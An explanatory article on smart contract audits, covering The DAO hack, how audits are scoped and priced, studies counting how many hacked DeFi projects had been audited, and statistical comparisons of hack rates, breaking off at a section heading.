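# What hacks of audited smart contracts show about the limits of review before deployment

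## What does a smart contract audit check?

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and holds and moves assets. A blockchain is a public ledger that a network of independent computers keeps and checks, with no single operator. Anyone can send money to a smart contract or call one of its public functions, and the program then does what its code prescribes. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a beginner's guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, compares such a program to a vending machine, which releases an item when someone inserts the right coins and presses the right button, without a clerk's approval.

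Smart contracts hold money and strangers can access them at any time, so many developers pay outside specialists to look for security flaws before launch. In this review, called an audit, the specialists examine specified code for a limited time and write a report. Thieves have still robbed audited projects. How often this happens, and why, is evidence of how much protection an audit can provide.

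### Code that nobody can patch

By default, developers on a blockchain can't repair a flaw by shipping an update, as an ordinary software company would, or recall a wrong payment, as a bank sometimes can. The code at a given Ethereum address never changes, and no operator can remove a transaction from the ledger once the network has accepted it, even if the sender tricked the contract. *Smart contract security*, a guide for Ethereum developers, describes stolen assets as "extremely difficult to track and mostly irrecoverable".

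Developers who want to be able to repair a contract have to build in that ability beforehand. *Upgrading smart contracts*, from the same website, describes several methods, including a popular one called the proxy. Users interact with the proxy, a contract that stores their balances and the address of a second contract containing the logic. The proxy forwards every call to that address. To upgrade, the developers put a new logic contract on the blockchain and replace the old address in the proxy with the new one. The old logic contract remains on the blockchain unchanged, but users now run different code.

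Whoever can change the address a proxy points to can change the rules that govern users' funds. A project can therefore give that power to a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of key holders sign, such as three out of five. It can also add a timelock, a delay between decision and change that gives users time to leave but also slows down urgent repairs. If a contract has no upgrade mechanism, the code the auditors read can stay in use for as long as the blockchain runs, including any flaws. When a contract uses a proxy, the audit covers only the version the auditors read, which may later be replaced.

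Much of the money in smart contracts is in decentralized finance (DeFi), where programs provide lending, trading and similar services in place of a bank or an exchange. A protocol is a set of smart contracts and supporting systems that provides one such service. Most protocols depend on other systems. A lending protocol, for example, needs the current price of its borrowers' collateral, which it gets from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data to smart contracts. A bridge moves assets from one blockchain to another.

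DeFi also has flash loans, which have no counterpart in ordinary banking. *Decentralized finance (DeFi)*, Ethereum's introduction to the field, explains that anyone can borrow without collateral if they repay within the same transaction. If they don't, the whole transaction reverts, undoing the loan and everything done with it. So an auditor can't assume that an attacker is short of money, because any user might control an enormous sum for the length of one transaction.

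### The DAO

Auditing became routine after the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. Backers paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that would let them vote on which projects to finance. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the code. Its co-founder Christoph Jentzsch had expected the fund to raise about $5 million, according to Leising, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the affair. It raised roughly $150 million, which Jentzsch (2016), in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned*, called an order of magnitude more than anyone could have expected.

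On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain the DAO, a fund on Ethereum. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, likens the flaw to a cash machine that pays out before deducting the amount from the account, so that a customer can withdraw repeatedly against the same balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, and estimates of its value range from $54 million to $60 million.

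The DAO had been reviewed. Leising reports that Slock.it paid Deja vu Security, a Seattle firm, $10,000 for an audit in March 2016, and that Jentzsch spent a week there working with the firm's team. The designer of Solidity, the contract's language, had also gone through the code, according to *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a Hacking Distributed blog post from the day of the theft. The code was also open for anyone to read.

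The scope of the paid audit is harder to establish. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) notes that the only report Slock.it had linked to was three pages long, and that Deja vu's chief executive would not discuss the work without the client's written consent. Outsiders could not tell from this whether the faulty lines were already in the version the firm had read.

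Three days before the theft, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that a forum user had confirmed a newly publicised weakness in The DAO's code. Slock.it's chief operating officer had already announced that no funds were at risk.

The fund's rules locked the attacker's takings for 27 days, and on 20 July most of the Ethereum community moved to an altered ledger that returned the investors' money. A minority kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Ordinary victims can't count on this kind of remedy. Sirer, who had joined two colleagues in May in calling for a moratorium on The DAO, traces the start of the audit industry to this episode.

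### From a fixed version to a published report

An audit starts by defining its scope, which is the files, the exact version and the system boundary that the auditors will examine. Programmers save each version of their code as a commit, a snapshot with a unique identifier, and a careful report quotes that identifier. OpenZeppelin (2016) was already doing so in December 2016, the year of The DAO hack. Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Cost in 2027*, a buyer's guide from a company that sells audits, advises clients to send every bidder the same commit and the same list of integrations, which are the outside systems the code connects to. The price rises with the amount of code, so the scope is partly a budget decision, and the auditors have not agreed to review anything the client leaves out.

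Keeping the code unchanged during an audit can be hard. ConsenSys Diligence's *Zer0* (2021), an audit report, records that the client sent new versions on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday of the same week. The auditors warned that this "may have an impact on the review quality".

Once the version of the code is fixed, the auditors run automated tools on it. Static analysers flag suspicious patterns in the code without executing it. Fuzzers execute it with many random inputs to check whether any of them breaks an invariant, a property that should hold in every state of the program, such as assets covering debts. Some projects also use formal verification, in which specialists state the desired properties mathematically and prove that a model of the contract satisfies them. The proof covers only the properties they specified.

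Auditors then read the source code themselves, along with white papers, design documents and anything else that describes its purpose. For its audit of the Digix project, ChainSecurity developed a functional specification with the client and checked the contracts against it. *DeFi Auditing*, by Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, reviews 45 reports by nine prominent firms and finds the same two parts, tool-assisted and manual analysis, followed by recommended repairs.

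An unusually detailed set of figures from 2019 suggests why firms still pay for manual review. Trail of Bits' *246 Findings From our Smart Contract Audits* sorted the results of 23 of the firm's paid audits by whether an automated tool could ever have caught them. The firm put almost half of the 246 findings beyond any tool it could foresee, often because understanding the problem required wider knowledge of blockchains and markets. It thought tools could in principle catch 21 of the 27 findings that were both severe and easy to exploit. These are the firm's own judgements about hypothetical tools, and they predate language models that can review code.

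Auditors grade each problem they report. ConsenSys Diligence (2021) used "minor" for subjective matters such as readability and "medium" for objective faults that are not security vulnerabilities, which leaves the higher grades for exploitable flaws. Trail of Bits graded how difficult a flaw was to exploit as well as how severe it was, since a catastrophic flaw that almost nobody could exploit is less urgent than one that anyone could.

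The client then fixes whichever of the reported problems it chooses. Most audits include a fix review, in which the auditors check that each change solved the reported problem without introducing another.

The audit ends with a report. ChainSecurity's report on DAOstack is typical. It covers only a listed set of source files, describes the use of tools and expert reading, and records that the client fixed several issues before deployment. The firm's Digix report has a separate disclaimer at the back. These reports do not certify that a contract is safe, and Ethereum's security guide advises developers not to treat an audit as a complete safeguard.

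### Who does the reviewing, and for how much

In a traditional audit, a firm assigns a small team to review the code for a fixed period, usually at an hourly or weekly rate that depends on the team's size and experience. The team gets to know the design well, but a few people can think of only so many ways to attack it. Some researchers work alone and charge less, but then usually only one person reviews the code.

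In an audit contest, the project puts up a prize pool and independent reviewers compete to find flaws in the same code over a fixed period. The organisers divide the money by the severity of each reviewer's findings. Contests usually draw 100 to 500 researchers, according to Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing* (2026). Len (2024), writing for the audit firm Runtime Verification, acknowledges that contests are cost-effective and cites a $1.1 million allocation by the project zkSync, but warns against relying on them alone.

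A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and it normally begins once the contract is live. Immunefi, the largest bounty platform, has paid out more than $110 million through over 400 programmes, by Sherlock's count. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, the security researcher samczsun describes the accepted sequence as tests during development, audits and contests before deployment, then a bounty. He calls bounties passive because the project posts a reward and waits, whereas an audit client pays for reviewers' time.

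Audits cost less than the sums at stake might suggest. Sherlock's survey of quotes from 2025 and early 2026 lists prices from $5,000 for a simple token to more than $250,000 for a large system spanning several blockchains. Most DeFi audits cost between $25,000 and $100,000, and each further check of the repairs adds $5,000 to $20,000. Sherlock's guidelines allow about 3 days for an audit contest on 500 lines of code, 18 days for 3,000 lines and 38 days for 6,000 lines, or very roughly 160 lines a day. Its buyer's guide, updated in November 2026, allows about a week for basic contracts and three to five weeks or longer for complex ones.

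These figures come from a seller. The academic paper *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an audit costs from $5,000 to over $50,000 and takes from a few days to several months. The two sources agree at least on the low end of the price range.

Clients pay partly for the auditor's reputation. Sherlock notes that a certificate from a top firm impresses investors and exchanges however thorough the review was. Some clients therefore have a reason to care more about getting the certificate than about having their code examined closely.

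### Four ways to be robbed after an audit

A project is called "audited" if any part of it has been audited, and that part may not be the one that failed. Thefts from audited projects can come about in four ways, which reflect very differently on the reviewers.

- An *in-scope miss* is a flaw that was present in the code and version the auditors reviewed and that they did not report.
- An *unfixed finding* is a flaw that they did report and that the project left alone or repaired only in part.
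- An *out-of-scope loss* runs through something that no audit had examined, such as a neighbouring contract, an oracle or the computer of a key holder.
- *Drift* is change after the audit, whether in the code, its settings or its surroundings. A repair that introduces a fresh flaw belongs here if nobody reviewed it.

A hack is direct evidence of how well auditors find flaws only when it exploits a flaw that was within the audit's scope and that they missed. If they reported the flaw and the client didn't fix it, the hack reflects on the client. A loss from something outside the scope reflects on whoever set the scope. Hacks made possible by changes after the audit raise the question of how long an audit stays valid.

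Classifying real cases requires more than the audit report. Feng and colleagues used three groups: the report mentioned the exploited flaw, the auditors had searched for that type of flaw without detecting it, or the report did not mention it at all. When a report does not mention a flaw, the auditors may have read the faulty code and missed the problem, the code may have been outside the audit's scope, or the developers may have written it after the audit. Telling these apart requires comparing the reviewed commit with the code that was attacked. Outsiders could not do that for The DAO, the best-known theft in the field, so it remains unclear whether the auditors missed the flaw in code they reviewed (an in-scope miss) or the developers introduced it afterward (drift).

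### Why these failures can be counted

Outsiders can judge how well a smart contract audit worked. They can't do this for pre-launch reviews in most industries, because the product's internals, the reviewers' report and the eventual losses are all private. Anyone can inspect a smart contract on the blockchain and see when money left it and how much. Many audit reports are also public and name the version reviewed. Feng and colleagues could therefore use public lists from security firms and news sites to collect 181 attacks between April 2018 and April 2022, and check which victims had been audited beforehand.

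The record is incomplete. Trail of Bits kept five of its 23 reports private, and Deja vu's silence about The DAO shows that client confidentiality can permanently prevent outsiders from studying a case. A more serious gap is that lists of incidents omit any flaw that the auditors missed and no thief has found. The number of thefts is therefore only a minimum for the number of misses, and it doesn't show the auditors' recall, the share of real flaws that they find.

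## What share of hacked projects had been audited?

Published estimates of the share of hacked projects that had been audited range from a fifth to more than nine tenths. Two 2026 studies that describe their methods in some detail both put the share at about half. Both also conclude that attackers stole most of the money taken from audited projects through routes no auditor had examined, though one study supports that conclusion better than the other.

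### Four years of findings and thefts

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares two sets of public records from January 2022 to late March 2026. The first contains 23,818 findings from the audit reports of 22 security firms. The second contains 218 thefts, worth about $7.76 billion in total, from the archive of rekt.news, a website that publishes accounts of crypto thefts. Beyer, who works at the audit firm Oak Security, started with 242 archive entries and removed editorial pieces, rug pulls (frauds in which a project's own developers take the money) and entries without a usable loss figure.

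Beyer counts a project as audited if it had any public audit before the theft. By this definition, 105 of the 218 thefts (48%) hit audited projects, which lost about $4.3 billion, or 55% of the total stolen. The yearly figures vary widely (percentages are calculated from Beyer's numbers).

| Year | Thefts | Thefts from audited projects | Total losses | Audited projects' share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
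| 2022 | 46 | 23 (50%) | $2.91 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | 53 | 37 (70%) | $1.28 billion | 64% |
| 2024 | 45 | 23 (51%) | $1.08 billion | 32% |
| 2025 | 59 | 17 (29%) | $2.36 billion | 71% |
| 2026, to 27 March | 15 | 5 (33%) | $0.13 billion | 31% |

In 2025 audited projects had their lowest share of thefts but their highest share of losses, at 71%. Their share of losses was so high because of the theft of about $1.43 billion from the exchange Bybit, where attackers deceived the people who approved transfers. Without Bybit, audited projects' share of losses falls to about 26% for 2025, and from 55% to 45% for the whole period.

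Losses are this concentrated throughout the record. Bybit alone accounts for 18.4% of the money, the eight largest of the 218 thefts for 50.6%, and the twenty largest for 71.4%. The average phishing theft cost $126 million, but the median was $6.5 million. Any share measured in dollars therefore depends mostly on how a few very large cases are classified.

### What auditors report and what loses money

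The problems that auditors report most often mostly differ from those that cause the largest losses. Beyer found that logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks make up 37.6% of findings but only 3.8% of losses. Stolen private keys (the secret codes that control an account) and phishing caused 44% of losses and hardly appear in audit reports. Access control, the rules for who may call which function, is the only category in the top four for both findings and losses.

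Beyer groups stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and hijacked votes as "human-vector" attacks and attributes 49.6% of all losses to them. That share is probably too low, judging by the paper's own figures. The paper describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin Network in March 2022 as a compromise of five of nine validators' keys, but its human-vector total for all of 2022 is only $502 million, so that total can't include Ronin. Including Ronin would raise the share for the full period to about 58%.

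By number of thefts, human-vector attacks were only 69 of the 218, or 32%. Other firms have found the same difference between counts and dollars. In Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026), smart contract bugs account for 44 of the quarter's 67 incidents but only about 11% of the money. CertiK's *Hack3D H1 2026 Report* (2026) attributes 204 incidents in the first half of the year to flaws in code, more than to any other cause, but those incidents account for $152 million of the more than $1.3 billion lost. Flaws in code are still a common cause of theft, but they haven't caused most of the largest losses.

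A type of flaw that auditors handle well should show up as many findings and few losses, because a flaw that auditors report and the client repairs before launch adds to the findings but not to the thefts. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that auditors look for the wrong things. The data do support Beyer's narrower point that an audit of source code can't reveal how a project's staff look after their keys.

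The paper is less reliable on how audit findings have changed over time. It says that the share graded critical or high stayed between 15% and 17% in every complete year, but its own figures are 22.7% for 2022, 16.8% for 2023, 16.0% for 2024 and 15.0% for 2025. The 2022 figure is outside that range, and the share fell by about a third over the four years. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that developers began to write safer code, because the set of firms publishing reports also changed, growing from twelve in 2022 to seventeen in 2024.

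### Recounting the twelve largest cases

Beyer argues that audits were mostly not at fault because nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects had causes outside the normal scope of an audit. The other three thefts were from Nomad, a bridge whose developers changed the code after the audit had begun; Euler, a lending protocol; and Qubit, a lending protocol with its own bridge.

The causes that Beyer names as outside normal audit scope cover only eight of the other nine cases. Four were key thefts (Poloniex, Harmony, HTX and Orbit), and Bybit was a phishing attack. Attackers reached Mixin through a cloud supplier, took over Beanstalk's voting system and, in Beyer's description, replayed a signature against the BNB Bridge. The ninth case is FEI/Rari, a lending service that lost $80 million in April 2022, which the paper itself attributes to reentrancy. Auditors routinely look for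 this code flaw, which was also exploited in The DAO hack.

Rari's developers had already dealt with a related problem. In a March 2022 account, republished as Dedaub's *Rari Capital Vulnerability*, they said that researchers had found a reentrancy flaw in one of a handful of "audited changes" to code copied from another lending protocol, and that the audits had missed it. According to Rekt's *Fei Rari*, the repair left one function unprotected, and the thief used it the following month. It is unclear whether an auditor had checked the repair.

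The BNB Bridge is also a doubtful case. BNB Chain, which ran the bridge, said the attacker had forged a low-level proof in a common library. The bridge's software should have rejected the false proof but accepted it, so this was also a flaw in code, although the library may have been outside the scope of any audit.

With both cases moved, seven of the twelve had causes outside the code and five were code flaws. Code flaws' share of the losses rises from 14% to 34%. The 34% is based on Beyer's value of $586 million for the BNB theft, but Zellic's *Binance Bridge Hack in Layman's Terms* notes that only about $100 million of the stolen tokens left the blockchain. At that value, code flaws would account for 23% of the losses.

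Beanstalk could arguably count as a code flaw as well, since voting rules are also code. If it does, the list splits evenly. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the exploited code differed from what it had reviewed, and that the developers disputed this. Rekt's *Beanstalk* adds that Omniscia's report does comment on the governance contract.

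The list also omits at least two hacks larger than its smallest entries, which are $80 million. Cetus, an exchange protocol, lost $223 million in May 2025, which Beyer calls the year's largest DeFi loss. Rekt's *Cetus* names three firms that had audited it, one of which, Zellic, said that the flawed library was outside its scope. Balancer, another exchange protocol, lost more than $128 million in November 2025, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. Trail of Bits says in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that it had reviewed the affected pools in 2022, but that the review excluded a mathematical library.

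Beyer's 2025 total for audited projects cannot include both Cetus and Balancer either, because they lost $351 million together and only about $240 million remains after subtracting Bybit. If the overall loss figure includes both thefts, labelling them as audited could raise audited projects' share of losses from 55% to as much as 60%. The split among the twelve largest would not change, because Cetus and Balancer would replace Qubit and FEI/Rari, and all four thefts exploited code flaws.

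### Half a year, case by case

The share of hacked projects that had been audited is weak evidence about auditors unless someone also checks what each audit covered. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) made this check in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, which covers 135 incidents between 1 January and 29 June 2026, with reported losses of $939.86 million. They found candidate incidents by searching social media, company statements, exploit databases and the hack list kept by DefiLlama, a site that tracks DeFi data. For audited projects, they read every public audit report they could find and compared its scope with the attacker's path.

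A search for earlier public audits of the 135 hacked projects found one for 68 of them (50.4%) and none for 35. The evidence for the other 32 was too thin to tell whether they had been audited. If all 32 had been, the share would be 74%.

Of the 68 hacks of audited projects, 46 exploited something outside the scope of every audit the researchers had found. Another 20 exploited something within the scope of at least one audit, and there was not enough public evidence to classify the last 2. So about 15% of all the incidents are known to have involved code or logic that an auditor had agreed to examine.

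The imbalance is far greater by value, with out-of-scope cases accounting for 94.4% of the money lost by the audited projects. Most of that comes from two thefts, $292 million from Kelp DAO and $285 million from Drift Protocol, which began with compromised infrastructure and compromised signers. Without those two, the share is 72.1%, or $104 million of $144 million. Out-of-scope cases still account for most of the losses, but the share from code that auditors had agreed to review rises from about a twentieth to about a quarter.

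The 20 in-scope cases are the closest either study comes to a count of auditors' misses, but the number of proven in-scope misses could be well below 20. Gattermayer and colleagues count a case as in scope if the reviewed version contained the affected code ("confirmed"), or if the code fell within the audit's stated scope but nobody had matched the version ("probable"). They don't say how many of the 20 belong to each grade, and they name only two cases, Makina Finance and Ekubo Protocol, in which they verified the identifier of the reviewed code. In some of the others, the developers may have introduced the flaw after the audit. The classification also doesn't separate flaws the auditors missed from flaws they reported but the developers didn't fix.

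The 46 also vary. They include stolen keys and hijacked websites, which no code review could have caught, and flaws in contracts that a project deployed after its last audit, which another audit might have caught.

In the 20 in-scope cases, the closest relevant audit was often old by the time of the theft. The gap ranged from 3 to 56 months, with a median of 18. It was less than six months in three cases, 6 to 23 months in nine, and at least two years in eight. A long gap gives developers time to change the code, but it also gives thieves time to find a flaw that was there from the start. Nobody can tell which happened without matching the audited version of the code to the exploited one.

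### Three earlier counts

Older figures differ. The security firm Halborn publishes a report on the 100 largest DeFi hacks. In the 2025 edition, which covers 2014 to 2024, only 20% of the hacked protocols had been audited, and they accounted for 10.8% of the $10.77 billion in losses. The report's summary doesn't define "audited". The previous edition, which covers 2016 to 2023, also lists 20% as audited but only 39% as not audited, leaving about two fifths in neither group.

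Halborn's share of 10.8% comes to about $1.16 billion over eleven years, while Beyer attributes $2.59 billion to audited projects for 2022 to 2024 alone. The two must have used different definitions or different lists of cases.

A second low figure for the share of projects audited comes from Tong's *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, an article for the audit firm Zellic. Tong counted 15 of the 20 largest hacks then on the rekt.news leaderboard as unaudited, including Nomad. Beyer, working from the same website, counts Nomad as audited. Neither is mistaken, because Quantstamp had audited the project, but only 18.6% of the code matched when Tong compared the live version of the contract that failed with the version Quantstamp had reviewed.

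| Count | Period | Incidents | From audited projects | Audited projects' share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer | January 2022 to March 2026 | 218 | 48% | 55% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues | January to June 2026 | 135 | 50%, with 24% unknown | 77% |
| Halborn, 2025 edition | 2014 to 2024 | 100 largest | 20% | 10.8% |
| Tong | Leaderboard of all-time largest | 20 largest | 25% | Not given |

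The most quoted figure, that 92% of hacked contracts had passed an audit, is missing from this table because nobody can check it. It comes from *Smart Contract Audits Have Failed* (Fang, 2023), a blog post by the chief executive of AnChain.AI, a blockchain security company. The post covers only 2022 and gives 91.96% once as a share of $2.81 billion in losses and once as a share of hacked contracts, which are different quantities. Fang offered the data on request but published no list of cases, and the post advertises a monitoring product as the remedy for failed audits. For the same year, Beyer found that half of the hacked projects had been audited and that they accounted for half of the losses.

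*The Audit Paradox* (Carlos, 2026) wrongly presents the 92% figure as the result of a longitudinal study of hacks from 2020 onward. It also quotes Halborn's 10.8% correctly at first, but then says that the other 89.2% of losses came from audited contracts, the reverse of what Halborn reported. The 92% figure should not be used as an estimate, because no case list has been published for it.

### Why the counts disagree

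Much of the disagreement comes from whether the project or the code that failed must have been audited. When the project is counted, a single old audit of one contract is enough. Most of those cases become unaudited if the audit must have covered the code that failed, as Tong required. By that stricter standard, the audited share in the 2026 dataset would fall from 50% to 15%, or the 20 in-scope cases. That is close to the older low figures, although there is no sign that Halborn counted this way.

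The choice of incidents affects the audited share almost as much. For the first half of 2026, Quill Audits counted 87 DeFi hacks and $935 million in losses, while the bug bounty platform Immunefi counted 207 hacks and $972 million, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). CertiK counted 344 incidents and $1.31 billion, according to The Defiant's *CertiK Says H1 2026 Web3 Losses Topped $1.31B* (2026). CertiK's count has about four times as many incidents as Quill Audits' but only 40% more in losses, because the longer lists mostly add small thefts. Half of the incidents in CertiK's count cost less than $139,000. If small projects buy fewer audits, a longer list will have a lower audited share simply because it includes more small projects.

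The public databases also don't draw on a common record. SlowMist, a security firm, lists 2,142 hack events in its database, while Beyer began with 242, though SlowMist's count isn't limited to Beyer's four years. Hacken counted 67 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, while DefiLlama had counted 83 before the quarter ended, as Pinkston (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 Breaks Record with 83 Crypto Hacks, $755M Stolen*. The rekt.news archive favours thefts large or strange enough to write about. Anonymous authors write its articles, and the site disclaims responsibility for them. Beyer relies on the archive both for the list of thefts and for which victims had an audit.

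Missing records tend to lower the measured share of hacked projects that had been audited. A project looks unaudited if the client never published the audit or if nobody looked up a public one, and the latter may be why Cetus is missing from Beyer's list. More thorough searches find more audits. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security Report* (2026) mentions six audited protocols that attackers exploited that quarter, while Gattermayer and colleagues, who searched audit archives project by project, found 68 over the half-year.

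Even when all the reports are available, someone has to judge whether a theft fell within an audit's scope, and the Beanstalk dispute suggests how much informed people can disagree. One person made each judgement in the 2026 dataset, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. Beyer classified cases using AI-assisted tools under human oversight and also published no agreement rate.

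All of these authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Halborn and Zellic sell audits, and in their counts most victims had none. Fang's company was promoting an alternative to audits, and in Fang's count nearly every victim had bought an audit. Beyer's employer sells audits, as does ack3, which employs two of the three authors of the 2026 dataset, and in both studies most losses fall outside what an auditor could catch. The ack3 paper also mentions the company's AI scan, which looks beyond the agreed scope of an audit. Gattermayer and colleagues declare the conflict and have released their data. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they gave every author a reason to prefer one answer when a case was ambiguous.

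Shares by value can also become outdated quickly. Rekt's listing from autumn 2026 includes thefts of $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget and $320 million from the Liquid Network. Both happened after the period covered by the two studies' data. The Liquid theft exploited a software flaw, although the person responsible returned most of the money. A single loss of that size through audited code would have raised the in-scope share in the 2026 dataset from 5% to 34%.

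### Shares without a denominator

Even a perfect count of this kind could not show whether audits work. Suppose thieves rob 100 of 1,000 projects, and 50 of those 100 had been audited. If 800 of the 1,000 had been audited, thieves robbed about 6% of the audited projects and 25% of the rest. If only 200 had been audited, the two rates swap, although half of the victims had an audit in both cases. None of these counts includes how many audited and unaudited projects thieves left alone, or how much money each held and for how long.

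Carlos makes this mistake in concluding from Halborn's 10.8% that unaudited protocols are far more dangerous "per dollar at risk". Halborn reported dollars lost, not dollars at risk. Lists of the largest hacks are also skewed toward audited projects, because a project must hold a lot of money to lose a lot, and projects with a lot of money can more easily afford an audit. Audited projects could fill the top of such a list even if every audit made its client safer.

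Beyer warns against concluding from the 48% figure that audits don't reduce losses, because most of the thefts had causes outside the audited scope. This weakens the evidence against auditors, but it doesn't show that audits work. Gattermayer and colleagues go further and say that their data can't be used to estimate how effective audits are.

The 20 in-scope cases of early 2026 are few compared with the 4,098 findings graded critical or high in Beyer's collection, but they may undercount the flaws that auditors missed. A missed flaw is counted only if a thief uses it, and that seems to be rare. Beyer cites a 2021 study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable, of which attackers had exploited fewer than 2%. Some of those warnings were surely false alarms, but if attackers exploit real flaws at anything like that rate, auditors could be missing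 many for each one that ends in a theft.

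## Are audited projects hacked less often?

The two main comparisons of hack rates give different results. In data up to April 2022, thieves had hacked audited projects about a quarter as often as unaudited ones. A larger study, of projects launched up to January 2025, found no reliable difference between audited projects and similar unaudited ones. The larger study is better designed, but it can't rule out a modest benefit from audits. It also reports large benefits from audits by the biggest firms and from bug bounties, but those results depend on assumptions that probably don't hold.

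### A fourfold difference

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, apparently used the same list of 181 incidents as Feng and colleagues. To count projects that had not been attacked as well, it took the 776 protocols that DefiLlama listed on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain and checked them against two databases of audits. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.09%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.49%).

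Of the 56 hacked protocols, 41% had an audit, compared with 73% of all the protocols. If audits became more common and the hack rates for audited and unaudited protocols stayed the same, the audited share of victims would rise. For example, if 900 of 1,000 protocols were audited, about 37 of the 900 and 15 of the other 100 would be hacked. About 70% of the victims would then be audited, even though an audited protocol would still be only about a quarter as likely to be hacked as an unaudited one.

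Zhou and colleagues call their result "a rough approximation" because they could match only 56 victims to the list of protocols. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A 95% confidence interval calculated from their counts puts the hack rate for unaudited protocols at 2.3 to 6.3 times the rate for audited ones.

Timing is a more serious problem, because the audit records date from 20 June 2022, after all the attacks, and some projects may have bought their audits long after launch. Suppose 100 projects launch without an audit and thieves ruin 10 of them within months. Half of the 90 survivors later buy an audit. A researcher who then checks the records will find 45 audited projects with no hacks and 55 unaudited projects with 10 hacks, although no audit prevented a hack. The opposite error could also occur, because a project that bought its first audit in response to a hack would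 count as an audited victim. The published figures don't show which error was more common.

In a separate analysis of hacked projects only, the same paper found no strong evidence that preventive defences (an audit or the ability to pause the protocol) reduced the harm from a hack. This result doesn't show whether those defences make a hack less likely.

### Who buys an audit

Even with accurate dates, the comparison would be unfair because projects choose whether to buy an audit. If the projects that buy audits already differ in risk from those that don't, their hack rate reflects that difference as well as the auditors' work. This selection effect could make audits look either more or less effective than they are.

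*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of who buys audits. The current draft dates from October 2025, and Lyandres's web page *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* lists the study under its earlier title as forthcoming in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. The study links nearly 10,000 audit reports and bounty programmes to DeFi protocols. Its main sample has 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, of which 46% had hired an auditor before launch.

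The audited projects were larger and more complex. About 25% relied on an oracle, compared with 12% of the unaudited ones, and 34% ran on several blockchains, compared with 16%. A typical audited project held about four times as much money one day after launch. Lending protocols were more likely than others to buy an audit, and they had about four times the odds of being hacked. In a simple comparison of hack rates, some of the risk of lending would therefore appear to come from audits.

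Projects also seek more audits when danger becomes more visible. After six large hacks between 2021 and 2023, new projects that used oracles became about 5 percentage points more likely to hire one of the largest audit firms, relative to other new projects.

Comparing audited projects with unaudited ones can also overstate how much audits help, because founders who pay for an audit may also hire better programmers, test more thoroughly and guard their keys more carefully. Someone who copies another project's code in a weekend probably does none of this and skips the audit as well.

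Incident records can also bias the comparison. If thefts from tiny, unaudited projects are less likely to reach a public database, unaudited projects will look safer than they are.

### Comparing similar projects

Landsman and colleagues count a project as audited only if the audit came before launch, which avoids the timing problem in the earlier comparison. They report about 200 hacked projects, although the 4% rate in their summary statistics implies closer to 165. Nearly 80% of the hacks happened within six months of launch.

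The table lists their main results on the likelihood of a hack. A negative coefficient means fewer hacks. The standard error measures the uncertainty due to chance. If an estimate is smaller in size than about twice its standard error, the true effect could easily be zero. The methods use different scales, so coefficient sizes can't be compared directly across rows.

| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | In plain terms |
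|---|---|---|
| Any audit, adjusted for recorded traits | 0.304 (0.157) | 36% higher odds of a hack, borderline |
| Any audit, matched pairs | 0.145 (0.173) | No detectable difference |
| Any audit, FBI advice as instrument | 0.382 (1.582) | Too imprecise to use |
| Top-tier auditor, adjusted for recorded traits | 0.371 (0.181) | 45% higher odds of a hack |
| Top-tier auditor, corrected for who buys audits | 0.173 (0.254) | No detectable difference |
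| Top-tier auditor, ChatGPT as instrument | −1.710 (0.323) | Hacks almost eliminated |
| Top-tier auditor, mix of blockchains as instrument | −1.541 (0.307) | Hacks almost eliminated |
| Bug bounty, ChatGPT as instrument | −0.279 (0.132) | 28 percentage points fewer hacks |

The simplest regression, which the researchers call naive, adjusts for a project's size, sector, use of oracles and other recorded traits. It still found that audited projects had 36% higher odds of being hacked than unaudited ones. (When hacks are this rare, odds and probabilities are nearly the same.) The researchers don't conclude that audits cause hacks. They compare the result to the way neighbourhoods with more crime tend to have more police stations.

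To reduce selection bias, the study then paired 1,425 audited projects with 1,425 unaudited ones that had similar recorded traits. The difference in the odds of being hacked shrank to 16% and could easily have arisen by chance. But matching only accounts for recorded traits. Two lending protocols of the same size on the same blockchain may still differ in how original their code is or how skilled their programmers are.

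Landsman and colleagues next tried to account for unrecorded differences between projects by using an instrument. This is an outside event that pushes some projects to buy an audit for reasons unrelated to their risk. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi platform had undergone an independent code audit. The researchers reasoned that this would put the most pressure on projects whose token holders vote on decisions. After the announcement, audits became about 11 percentage points more common among these projects, relative to others. If audits prevent hacks, and the advice affected hacks only through audits, hacks should then have fallen in that group.

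The estimated change was not significant, but the test was too weak to be informative. Only 8% of the projects had this form of governance, and the standard error is four times the estimate. The 95% interval runs from almost no risk of being hacked to near-certainty. The FBI's warning may also have led projects to improve their security in other ways, which would make the test unreliable even with more data.

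### How large a benefit could the study have missed?

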